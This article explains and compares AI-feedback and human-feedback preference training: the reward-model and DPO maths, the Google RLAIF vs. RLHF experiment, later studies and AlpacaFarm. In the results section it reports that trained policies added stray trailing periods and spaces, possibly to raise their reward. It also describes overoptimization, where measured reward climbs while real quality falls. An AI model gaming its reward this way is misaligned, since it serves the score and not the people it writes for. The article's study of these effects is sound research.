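# AI feedback and human feedback in preference training: what the comparisons show

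## What differs when AI feedback replaces human feedback?

Preference training follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In preference training, a labeler judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and developers use many such judgments to train the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the labeling and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another language model does. The model being trained is called the policy.

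Cost is the obvious reason to replace human feedback with AI feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts the cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a label from a leading AI model at less than a cent. A clean test of whether the cheaper labels train an equally good policy would compare two policies whose training differs only in the labeler, but published comparisons often change several other things too.

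### Origins and present use

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and picked the better one, and their choices were used to train the reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to many kinds of written instructions with OpenAI's InstructGPT. AI labels followed in December 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the term RLAIF and used a language model to judge harmlessness while people still judged helpfulness. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) then introduced a framework for simulating human feedback. The first direct comparison also came in 2023, from a team at Google. Lee, Phatale and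 colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained separate policies on human and AI labels and asked people to judge the results.

AI feedback is now routine. Lambert calls RLAIF "a default method" in the training that follows pretraining, though he finds that human data is still used and expects larger operations to add it eventually. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly reports that developers now use much synthetic data, some of it generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, while human feedback keeps a central role. Outsiders mostly cannot tell what mixture of AI and human feedback went into a particular commercial model. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it.

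### The training pipeline

For example, one of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used is from a young man who is nervous about his first ever date the next day and would like tips. He will pick up a girl he met at a festival, and they will cycle to the beach. The policy has to summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train a pretrained model to imitate good examples, in this case summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. The resulting SFT model can already produce passable summaries.

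The next step is to collect preferences between pairs of responses. Stiennon and colleagues show two of their models' summaries of the beach post. Summary A mentions a girl the poster met a few days ago and a trip to the beach, and includes his questions about what to bring and what to do. Summary B mentions that this is his first ever date, that he will cycle there, and that he is nervous and excited. A labeler reads the post and both summaries, then chooses one. If the labeler prefers B, the dataset gains a record containing the prompt $x$ (the post), the preferred response $y_w$ (summary B) and the rejected response $y_l$ (summary A).

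Such records cover only the responses that somebody has labeled, and the policy will go on to write new ones. Developers therefore fit a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. To get from choices to numbers they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

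$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big],\qquad \Delta_\phi=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\Delta_\phi$ is the gap between the two scores, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of labeled pairs and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over it. In an invented example, the reward model gives summary B a score of 1.2 and summary A a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability that a labeler picks B is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37 if the labeler does pick B. If the labeler picks A instead, the loss is 1.17, and training raises A's score relative to B's. Adding the same constant to both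 scores doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes summaries of many posts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy toward the kind that score well. The objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

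In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. This step uses only the prompts from $\mathcal{D}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy writes, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to write summary B, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta=0.05$ the penalty lowers B's reward from 1.2 to about 1.08.

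Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. When responses differ too much from that training data, a high score may be unrelated to quality, and continued training can raise the measured reward while real quality falls (overoptimization).

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, starts from the fact that the penalized objective has a known best solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

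$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalizing sum that depends on the prompt alone. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but both responses in a pair share the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

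$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The quantity $h_\theta(x,y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write response $y$. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the loss on the beach pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of summary B and halves that of summary A, then with $\beta=0.1$ the loss drops to about 0.63. The policy writes no new summaries during training and learns only from pairs already in the dataset.

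### The step that changes

In the standard form of RLAIF, the AI labeler takes over only the choice between summary A and summary B. The post, the two summaries, the loss functions and the reinforcement learning can all stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the switch as replacing the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that an AI does.

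Lee and colleagues gave a language model instructions, the post, the two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and a closing prompt for the preferred number. They took the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one. Language models tend to favor one position regardless of content, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

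This procedure yields a graded label, such as 0.6 for summary B and 0.4 for summary A, whereas a person would just have chosen B. The form of the label therefore changes along with its source. Training on a choice of B always pushes the two scores further apart, while training on a label of 0.6 pushes them toward a gap of about 0.41, where the predicted probability of B is 0.6.

AI and human labelers can also differ in what they prefer. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's preference probability and the human one. If 70% of people would choose summary B but the AI labeler's probability of choosing it is 90%, thousands more AI labels on similar posts would move the reward model toward 90% rather than 70%. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but much less biased than AI labels.

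AI feedback can also replace the reward model. With a direct judge reward, developers prompt a language model to score each response during reinforcement learning and use those scores as the reward.

### What else tends to change

The first difference is the number of labels, because AI labels are so cheap. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* focuses on the case where AI labels outnumber human ones. If the policy trained with AI labels wins in that case, the larger number of labels may be the whole explanation. That result can matter a good deal to a developer with a fixed budget, but it is little evidence of how useful a single label is.

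The two labelers may also have judged different responses. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having the AI relabel pairs that people had already judged. In *Constitutional AI*, the AI judged new pairs, whereas the human harmlessness labels came from earlier collections. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) documents one of those collections, which held about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. All but about 2,000 of them used responses from a model that had not yet had any preference training. Whether they come from people or an AI, labels on an old model's mistakes may be of limited use for correcting a new one.

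The starting models also differ. Before reinforcement learning on AI feedback, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own revised, less harmful answers. Their human-feedback policies had no such stage. Even the Google study has a small mismatch. For summarization, the reward model for AI labels started from the SFT model, while the one for human labels started from the plain pretrained model. Each starting point gave about a percentage point more accuracy than the other for its type of label, so the choice looks defensible.

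AI and human labelers can also differ in ability. In the main Google experiments the labeler was PaLM 2 L, a far larger model than the policy, PaLM 2 XS. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's knowledge to another. A gain could therefore come from access to a stronger model rather than from AI feedback itself. Human feedback also varies between studies, so an AI labeler that matches one group of human labelers may not match another. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback, and the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports agreement of about 63% with crowdworkers who were vetted lightly, mostly on the quality of their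 writing.

Finally, an AI evaluator may favor the same kinds of responses as an AI labeler, which could bias the comparison toward policies trained on AI feedback. In the Google study, people made the final judgments, but an AI judge had helped choose which saved version of each policy they saw. The selection rule was the same for every policy, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't eliminate it.

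### What the measures show

**Labeler agreement** is the share of pairs on which the AI labeler picks the response that people picked. For a graded label, the response with the higher probability counts as the pick. Agreement measures the labels and doesn't directly measure the policy trained on them. A target of 100% isn't sensible, since the researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs. Agreement also depends on which pairs are included. For summarization, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human labeler had expressed high confidence, which are presumably easier. Agreement also counts all errors equally. A labeler that errs at random and one that always favors the longer response can have the same score, but training on their labels would produce different policies.

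**Reward model accuracy** is the share of held-out human comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. This measure is one step closer to the policy, but it favors reward models trained on human labels, because the test pairs come from the same source. It is also measured on responses like those in the labeled data. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses that were rare or absent in that data, and that high accuracy on the earlier responses does not guarantee good scoring of the new ones.

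The **win rate** is the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer one policy's response to another's. A win rate of 50% means they have no overall preference. It is the most useful single number in these experiments because it tests the finished policy, but it doesn't show how much better the preferred responses are. It also depends on which policies are compared. If two policies each beat the SFT model 70% of the time, evaluators may still prefer one to the other in a direct comparison. In a small study, a win rate statistically indistinguishable from 50% may only mean there were too few comparisons to detect a difference.

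Length also distorts win rates. Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of the gap between their larger human-feedback policy and its supervised counterpart. The usual correction is a **length-adjusted win rate**. Researchers fit a curve that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then use its prediction for equal lengths, so the result depends on how well the curve fits.

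Lee and colleagues measured safety by the **harmless rate**, the share of responses that evaluators judged harmless when rating each one separately. They chose it because many pairs of responses were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. The harmless rate does not measure whether a policy is useful. Bai and colleagues observe that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

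**Elo scores**, which come from chess, place several policies on one scale. Researchers collect win rates between pairs of policies and fit a score $E$ to each, so that policy 1 should beat policy 2 in this fraction of comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of 64%. Elo scores express the Bradley-Terry model in other units, and one unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and only within one set of comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports scores that are closer together than those the same team had earlier found for similar models. The paper attributes this mainly to a change in how the team sampled responses, and possibly to crowdworkers having grown used to better models.

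## Does AI feedback match human feedback on summarization and helpful dialogue?

Among the published comparisons, the experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to changing only the labeler. Human raters liked the policy trained on AI labels about as much as the one trained on human labels, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. The experiment was fairly small, though, and the result does not rule out a real difference in either direction.

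### The Google experiment

For summarization, Lee and colleagues used about 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries that OpenAI's labelers had judged. For helpful dialogue, they used more than 40,000 pairs of assistant replies from Anthropic's collection, in which crowdworkers had picked the more informative and honest reply. The researchers had PaLM 2 L label the same pairs, then trained two reward models for each task, one on the human labels and one on the AI labels.

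All the policies and reward models were versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. For summarization, the researchers first fine-tuned it on Reddit users' own summaries. For dialogue, they skipped this step and used a version that Google had already trained to follow instructions. In the results, "SFT" refers to the model that the policy started from in each task.

The reinforcement learning algorithm was a version of REINFORCE, which dates from 1992 and is simpler than PPO. The policy writes a whole response, and the reward model scores it once, after the last token. A second network, the value model, tries to predict that score from the text written so far. The policy's loss on one response is

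$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(R-V(s_t)\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the token at step $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before that token, $R$ is the reward and $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 halfway through a summary. If the finished summary earns 1.2, training makes the next token more likely, and if it earns 0.1, training makes that token less likely. The usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model also applies, with a weight of 0.05 against 0.95 for the reward. Both policies trained with the same settings.

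Human raters then saw a prompt with responses from several policies, such as SFT, RLHF and RLAIF, and ranked them from best to worst without ties. Each ranking gives pairwise results, so placing RLHF first, RLAIF second and SFT third counts as a win for RLHF over RLAIF and a win for each of them over SFT. The trained policies often left stray periods and spaces at the end of a summary, possibly because this raised the reward, and the researchers deleted these before the rating.

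### How PaLM 2 L labeled a pair

The summarization prompt first defines a good summary and explains four criteria (coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality), much as instructions for human labelers do. The post and two numbered summaries come next, followed by a request to explain which one is better. PaLM 2 L writes a rationale, which averages 61 tokens. The researchers append the rationale to the prompt, add the words "Preferred Summary=", and record the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They then repeat this with the summaries swapped.

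The post about the first date at the beach can show how the label is calculated, using invented probabilities. When summary A comes first, the model gives "1" a probability of 0.44 and "2" a probability of 0.36, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens. Dividing the probabilities of "1" and "2" by their total of 0.80 gives 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. When summary B comes first, "1" gets 0.60 and "2" gets 0.20, or 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A after the same division. The label is the average over both orders, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for A.

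In this example the model favors whichever summary it sees first. The real PaLM 2 L stuck to one position in 18% of pairs, and in 94% of those cases it was the first. Averaging the two orders tends to pull such conflicting answers toward the middle. To train on a graded label, the researchers used a loss that weights both possible choices. If $q$ is the label's probability for B and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for B minus its score for A, the loss is

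$$-\,q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Human and AI labels can push the reward model in opposite directions even when both favor B. If the reward model already scores B higher by 0.8, training on a human choice of B would widen the gap, while training on the AI label of 0.60 would narrow it.

Lee and colleagues tried eleven versions of the prompt for summarization and fewer for dialogue. For each task they kept the one whose labels agreed most often with human labels on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. For summarization, the prompt described above reached 78.0% agreement, compared with 76.1% for a bare request to pick the better summary. For helpfulness, short instructions plus a rationale did best, at 69.1%. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help on either task, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Sampling 16 varied rationales for each pair and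 averaging the resulting labels also lowered agreement, to as little as 72.8%.

The rationales can be wrong. In one case, PaLM 2 L rejected a summary partly because of a claim that the poster's girlfriend had graduated from college, but the summary contains no such claim.

Human preferences entered the AI-labeled side of the experiment through the choice of prompt. This probably didn't matter much, since the best prompts beat the bare ones by only one or two points of agreement. Still, a developer with no human labels would have had to guess which prompt to use.

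### The results

The table gives the first-named policy's win rate, with and without adjustment for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF vs. SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF vs. SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF vs. RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Raters also preferred both trained policies to the summaries that Reddit users had written, 79% of the time for RLAIF and 80% for RLHF. None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF on these two tasks was statistically significant. (On a third task, harmlessness, RLAIF came out ahead.)

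RLAIF and RLHF both produced longer summaries than the SFT model, averaging 164 and 161 characters against its 132. Adjusting for length lowers RLAIF's win rate over SFT from 71% to 59% and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. More than half of each method's margin above 50% may therefore have come from writing longer summaries. The adjustment changes little in dialogue.

The length-adjusted 47% in the direct comparison looks like a slight edge for human feedback, but the adjustment itself may explain some of it. RLAIF's summaries were only three characters longer on average, too small a difference to obviously explain a three-point drop. The adjustment divides the length of RLAIF's summary by the length of the other summary. If RLAIF's summary is twice as long in one pair and half as long in the next, the ratios average 1.25, not 1. This makes RLAIF's summaries look longer than they are, so the correction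 can count against RLAIF where raters favor length. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect and suggest training the policies to write responses of similar length instead.

Human labels may be easier to match on dialogue than on summaries, because the dialogue labels came from lightly vetted crowdworkers and the summary labels came from OpenAI's closely trained labelers. AI feedback won 52% of the direct comparisons on dialogue and 50% on summaries, but a two-point gap is far too small to support a conclusion.

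Lee and colleagues also briefly mention an experiment on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences. After length adjustment, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement over SFT. This result is almost no evidence about how the two kinds of labels compare, because neither policy learned much.

### How close is a tie to equality?

The number of comparisons determines how large a difference could have gone undetected. Suppose the direct comparison on summaries rested on $n=500$ independent judgments. The 95% margin around a win rate of 50% would be

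$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{500}}\approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. A result of 50% would then be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 45.6% to 54.4%. For dialogue, the 52% would be compatible with anything from 47.6% to 56.4%.

The figure of 500 is an assumption, because Lee and colleagues report about 2,000 rated prompts in total without a count for each comparison. Those prompts had to cover several experiments, so 500 may be too high, and with 300 the margin would grow to 5.7 points. But three raters judged each prompt. If their judgments were independent, 500 prompts would yield 1,500 comparisons and a margin of 2.5 points. They weren't independent, because people looking at the same summaries tend to agree, and these raters' agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A margin of about four points seems a fair guess.

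Whether that interval is narrow enough to call the two kinds of feedback equal depends on how much either one improved the policy in the first place. In Elo terms, RLHF's 73% win rate against SFT on summaries, before length adjustment, corresponds to a lead of about 173 points. At the unfavorable end of the interval, 45.6%, RLAIF would trail RLHF by about 31 points. Even then, AI labels would have produced more than four-fifths of the improvement that human labels did, which is good evidence of rough parity.

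The evidence that RLAIF matches RLHF is weaker after adjusting for length. RLHF's lead over SFT drops to about 78 Elo points, and RLAIF's 47% win rate against RLHF puts it about 21 points behind, which is roughly a quarter of the improvement over SFT. If the margin of error is still 4.4 percentage points, RLAIF's win rate could be as low as 42.6%, which would put it 52 points behind, or two-thirds of the improvement. The true margin is probably wider, since the adjustment adds its own error. The adjusted results for dialogue fall in between. The best estimate there is an even split, but RLAIF could lose up to 40% of the improvement.

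A larger study could settle the question. Narrowing the margin of error to three percentage points would take about 1,070 independent comparisons. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52% would require about 4,900, more than twice the number of prompts in the whole Google study.

The ban on ties also affects the direct comparison. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and found that the two policies often wrote similar ones. A rater who has to choose between near-identical summaries chooses almost at random, which pulls the win rate toward 50%. For example, if 60% of the pairs were practically identical and raters preferred RLHF in 55% of the rest, RLHF's overall win rate would be only 52%. A win rate near 50% is still evidence of parity for ordinary use, since similar summaries are about equally useful, but it could hide a clear difference on the harder posts.

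### Small mismatches between the two sides

The graded AI labels indicated when a pair was close, which may have given AI feedback an advantage unrelated to whose preferences the reward model learned. Lee and colleagues could have checked this by rounding the AI labels to binary choices, but they report no such test.

The way the researchers chose which saved version of each policy to evaluate is a little more worrying. From every training run, they took four versions that scored high rewards on validation prompts. They had a language model compare each version's responses with the SFT model's, looked at roughly a dozen examples themselves, and picked the best version overall. If the judging model's preferences were similar to PaLM 2 L's, this step would have favored versions of the RLHF policy that a language model also rated highly, making the two policies more alike. With only four candidates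 per run, the effect is unlikely to be large.

Neither of these mismatches, nor the different starting points of the summarization reward models, looks large enough to turn a clear win for human labels into a tie. They could plausibly hide a difference of a point or two, but the experiment was too small to detect that anyway.

### Invented details and run-on sentences

Two policies can have the same win rate but make different mistakes. When Lee and colleagues compared summaries by eye, they noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes added plausible details that weren't in the post. One RLHF summary describes a poster worried about a heart problem as "20 years old", although the post neither gives nor implies an age. In another, people often describe the poster as "boring", while in the RLAIF summary of the same post the word is "good".

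The RLAIF policy seemed to write less fluently. Some of its summaries ran sentences together with commas, and several ended with "How do I get over this?" when the poster had not asked anything like that.

There is only thin evidence that AI feedback gives more accurate summaries and human feedback more readable ones. The researchers had people rank summaries from the two policies for accuracy, coverage and coherence on 70 examples, without telling them which policy wrote which. The differences were not significant. This doesn't rule the pattern out, because with 70 comparisons the margin of error is about 12 points, so only a large difference would have shown up.

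One of the paper's own examples goes against it. The poster bought a computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000. The RLHF summary gives both prices correctly, while the RLAIF summary gives the computer's price as 7,000.

### Later comparisons

Several later studies also trained policies on human and AI labels for the same kinds of data. The three that came closest to changing only the source of the labels used models instead of people to judge the results. They test whether the tie between AI and human feedback holds with other models and methods, but they can't replace the human ratings.

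*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has the most precise numbers. The researchers mainly wanted to combine human and AI labels, but they also trained policies on each kind alone. They used DPO on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and got the AI labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different company, compared the policies' responses with the SFT model's on 4,000 test prompts and was told to favor concise ones.

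On Reddit summaries, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels beat SFT 59.2% of the time, and the policy trained on the original human labels beat it 59.4% of the time. With this many prompts, a gap of a little over two points would have been statistically significant. This is a closer match than the Google study could establish, though a model judged the summaries. The win rate fell to 56.4% when the labels came from the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

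Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) also found signs of parity on summaries in *West-of-N*. They had Google's PaLM 2 Bison label the Reddit pairs with the Google study's prompt, then trained a preference model on the labels. That model picked the best and worst of 64 new summaries of each post as additional training pairs. Reward models trained on this fully synthetic data performed about as well as those that started from human labels. GPT-4, one of the judges, rated the AI-labeled versions highly, but Pace and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a bias in the evaluation.

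The results for dialogue are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues used Anthropic's combined data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Against the SFT model, the policy trained on AI labels had a win rate of 49.2%, and the one trained on the original human labels had a win rate of 51.0%. Neither figure is clearly different from 50%, so neither policy had improved much, possibly because the SFT model had already learned to imitate the responses people preferred, which left less for preference training to add.

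The main results in *RLTHF* show a much larger advantage for human labels on dialogue, 55.7% against 49.2% for AI labels. But Xu and colleagues had first cleaned up the human labels by training a reward model on all of them and reversing the 25% that conflicted with its predictions. The 6.5-point gap still suggests that the crowdworkers' choices contained useful information that GPT-4o's labels lacked, and that noise in the original human labels had hidden it. Xu and colleagues deliberately did not tune GPT-4o's prompt, so a better prompt might have recovered some of that information.

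Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested a labeler with only 125 million parameters on the same dialogue data. For each of five policy models, GPT-4 preferred the AI-labeled policy to the human-labeled one about half the time, though each comparison used only 100 prompts and so had a margin of error of about ten percentage points. On Reddit summaries, a separate reward model scored the AI-labeled policies higher at all four sizes tested. However, Tao and Li had first trained their labeler on part of the human labels, then used it to label the rest of the data. The study therefore shows that a small model can pass on human preferences without much loss, but it provides little evidence about a labeler like PaLM 2 L, which received only a prompt.

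*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) tested AI feedback on both Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. A language model chose between pairs of new responses while the policy was still training, and human evaluators preferred the resulting policies to ones trained with RLHF. That preference may come from the newer responses rather than the change of labeler, because the AI judged what the current policy wrote, while the RLHF reward model had learned from older responses.

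## Does the match hold for general instruction following?

In *AlpacaFarm*, the main early test on general instructions, human labels did better than AI labels. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on human labels to a fixed OpenAI model 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the policy trained on GPT-4's labels. The gap is only just statistically significant, and it may exist partly because the same group of crowdworkers supplied the human labels and judged the results.

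### How AlpacaFarm was set up

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, mainly wanted to simulate human feedback cheaply, so that others could test training methods before paying for human labels. They compared policies trained on human and AI labels as a side experiment.

All the policies started from LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions with example responses. They then had this SFT model write pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and labelers chose the better one in each pair. PPO used a further 20,000 unlabeled instructions as prompts.

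The 805 test instructions came from five public collections and were far more varied than Reddit posts. They included a question about the causes of the Great Depression, a request for help with handwriting, and a request for Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech as a rap song.

For the human labels, the researchers recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave 34 candidates a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. Under the guidelines, these workers were to consider helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, but also their own taste.

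The researchers built two AI labelers:

- **A single GPT-4 prompt** contained guidelines and worked examples, and GPT-4 judged five pairs at a time. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most probable answer, so its labels were very consistent.
- **A noisy pool** imitated the inconsistency of human labelers. It had 13 simulated annotators, five running on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on OpenAI's older Davinci003, with varied prompts. One prompt asked for a preference for long responses and another for short ones. The researchers then flipped 25% of the pool's labels at random.

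Before the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of human labelers on 65% of pairs. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the expected agreement to $0.75\times0.65+0.25\times0.35$, or about 58%.

### The win rates

Crowdworkers compared each policy's responses with those of Davinci003. The agreement and price figures for the GPT-4 prompt come from *AlpacaEval*, the team's later tool for evaluating models.

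| Source of labels | Agreement with human majority | Price per 1,000 labels | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66% | $300 | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 66% | $15 | 50% |
| Noisy pool | about 58% | $6 | 43% |
| None (SFT only) | n/a | n/a | 44% |

Human labels raised the win rate by 11 points over SFT, and GPT-4's labels raised it by about 6. These gains equal about 75 and 40 Elo points, so GPT-4's labels produced a little over half the improvement that human labels did, at a twentieth of the price per label.

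Crowdworkers saw no improvement in the policy trained on the noisy pool's labels. When the simulated annotators judged the same policy without the random flips, it looked much better than SFT, with a win rate of 47% compared with SFT's 37%. The researchers concluded that imitating human noise makes a simulation more realistic but trains a worse policy. The GPT-4 prompt is the fairer test of AI feedback because a developer would have no reason to add random errors to the labels.

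GPT-4 probably also supplied more labels than humans did. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 9,686 human-labeled pairs and 19,465 GPT-4-labeled pairs in the public AlpacaFarm data. When the user robkirk asked about the released models (*Difference from alpaca-farm-ppo-sim-gpt4-20k-wdiff*), the lab identified the GPT-4 policy in this comparison as "ppo-sim-gpt4-20k", a name that suggests it trained on the larger set. If so, the policy trained on human labels did better with about half as many pairs.

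### Is a five-point gap more than chance?

With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 percentage points. If the two win rates were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

$$\sqrt{1.76^2+1.76^2}\approx 2.5$$

The five-point gap is twice the standard error. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 4% or 5% of the time. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from roughly zero to ten points.

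This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty from the choice of test instructions. Both policies answered the same instructions and were compared with the same Davinci003 responses, so an instruction on which Davinci003 did badly would tend to help both. If the correlation between the two sets of results were 0.3, the standard error would fall to about 2.1 points and the gap would look more convincing. *AlpacaEval* uses paired tests for this reason.

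The calculation leaves out other sources of error. Each win rate comes from one trained policy, and a second training run on the same labels could easily have differed by a point or two. The researchers also tuned PPO separately for human and simulated labels, and the penalty for drifting from the SFT model was ten times as strong for human labels. The crowdworkers seem to have judged several saved versions of the human-label policy, and reporting the best one would inflate its score a little. The result is moderate evidence that human labels were better in this setting, but weak evidence of the size of the difference.

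### Overoptimization with noisy labels

The researchers also tested stronger optimization against each reward. They ran PPO for more steps and tried best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the SFT model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. More PPO steps or a larger $n$ should raise the measured reward.

With human labels, win rates rose at first and then fell while the measured reward kept climbing. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-$n$ did best at around 16 responses. The noisy pool reproduced this overoptimization, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not. With GPT-4's labels, picking the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the result with human labels.

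The researchers' explanation is that people label less consistently, which makes the reward model less accurate. They measured inconsistency, which they call the annotator's variance, as how often one label for a pair differed from the majority of three others. It was 0.35 for people, 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the pool without flips and 0.43 for the pool with them. *AlpacaEval* reports a higher figure of 0.19 for what appears to be the same GPT-4 prompt, still well below its 0.34 for people.

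Random label noise weakens the reward by shrinking the gaps between responses. Suppose 90% of labels would favor response B over response A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the share favoring B drops to 70% and the gap shrinks to about 0.85. B still ranks higher, but the true differences between responses are smaller relative to the reward model's errors, so a search through 1,024 responses is more likely to pick one that the reward model has overrated.

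Further tests support this account. Adding random flips to the single GPT-4 prompt's labels produced overoptimization, while labels from the 13 annotators without flips did not. In best-of-$n$ tests with flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, the win rate began to fall at 25%. These tests show that random errors are enough to cause overoptimization, but not that human inconsistency is mostly random error, since people can also disagree because their tastes differ.

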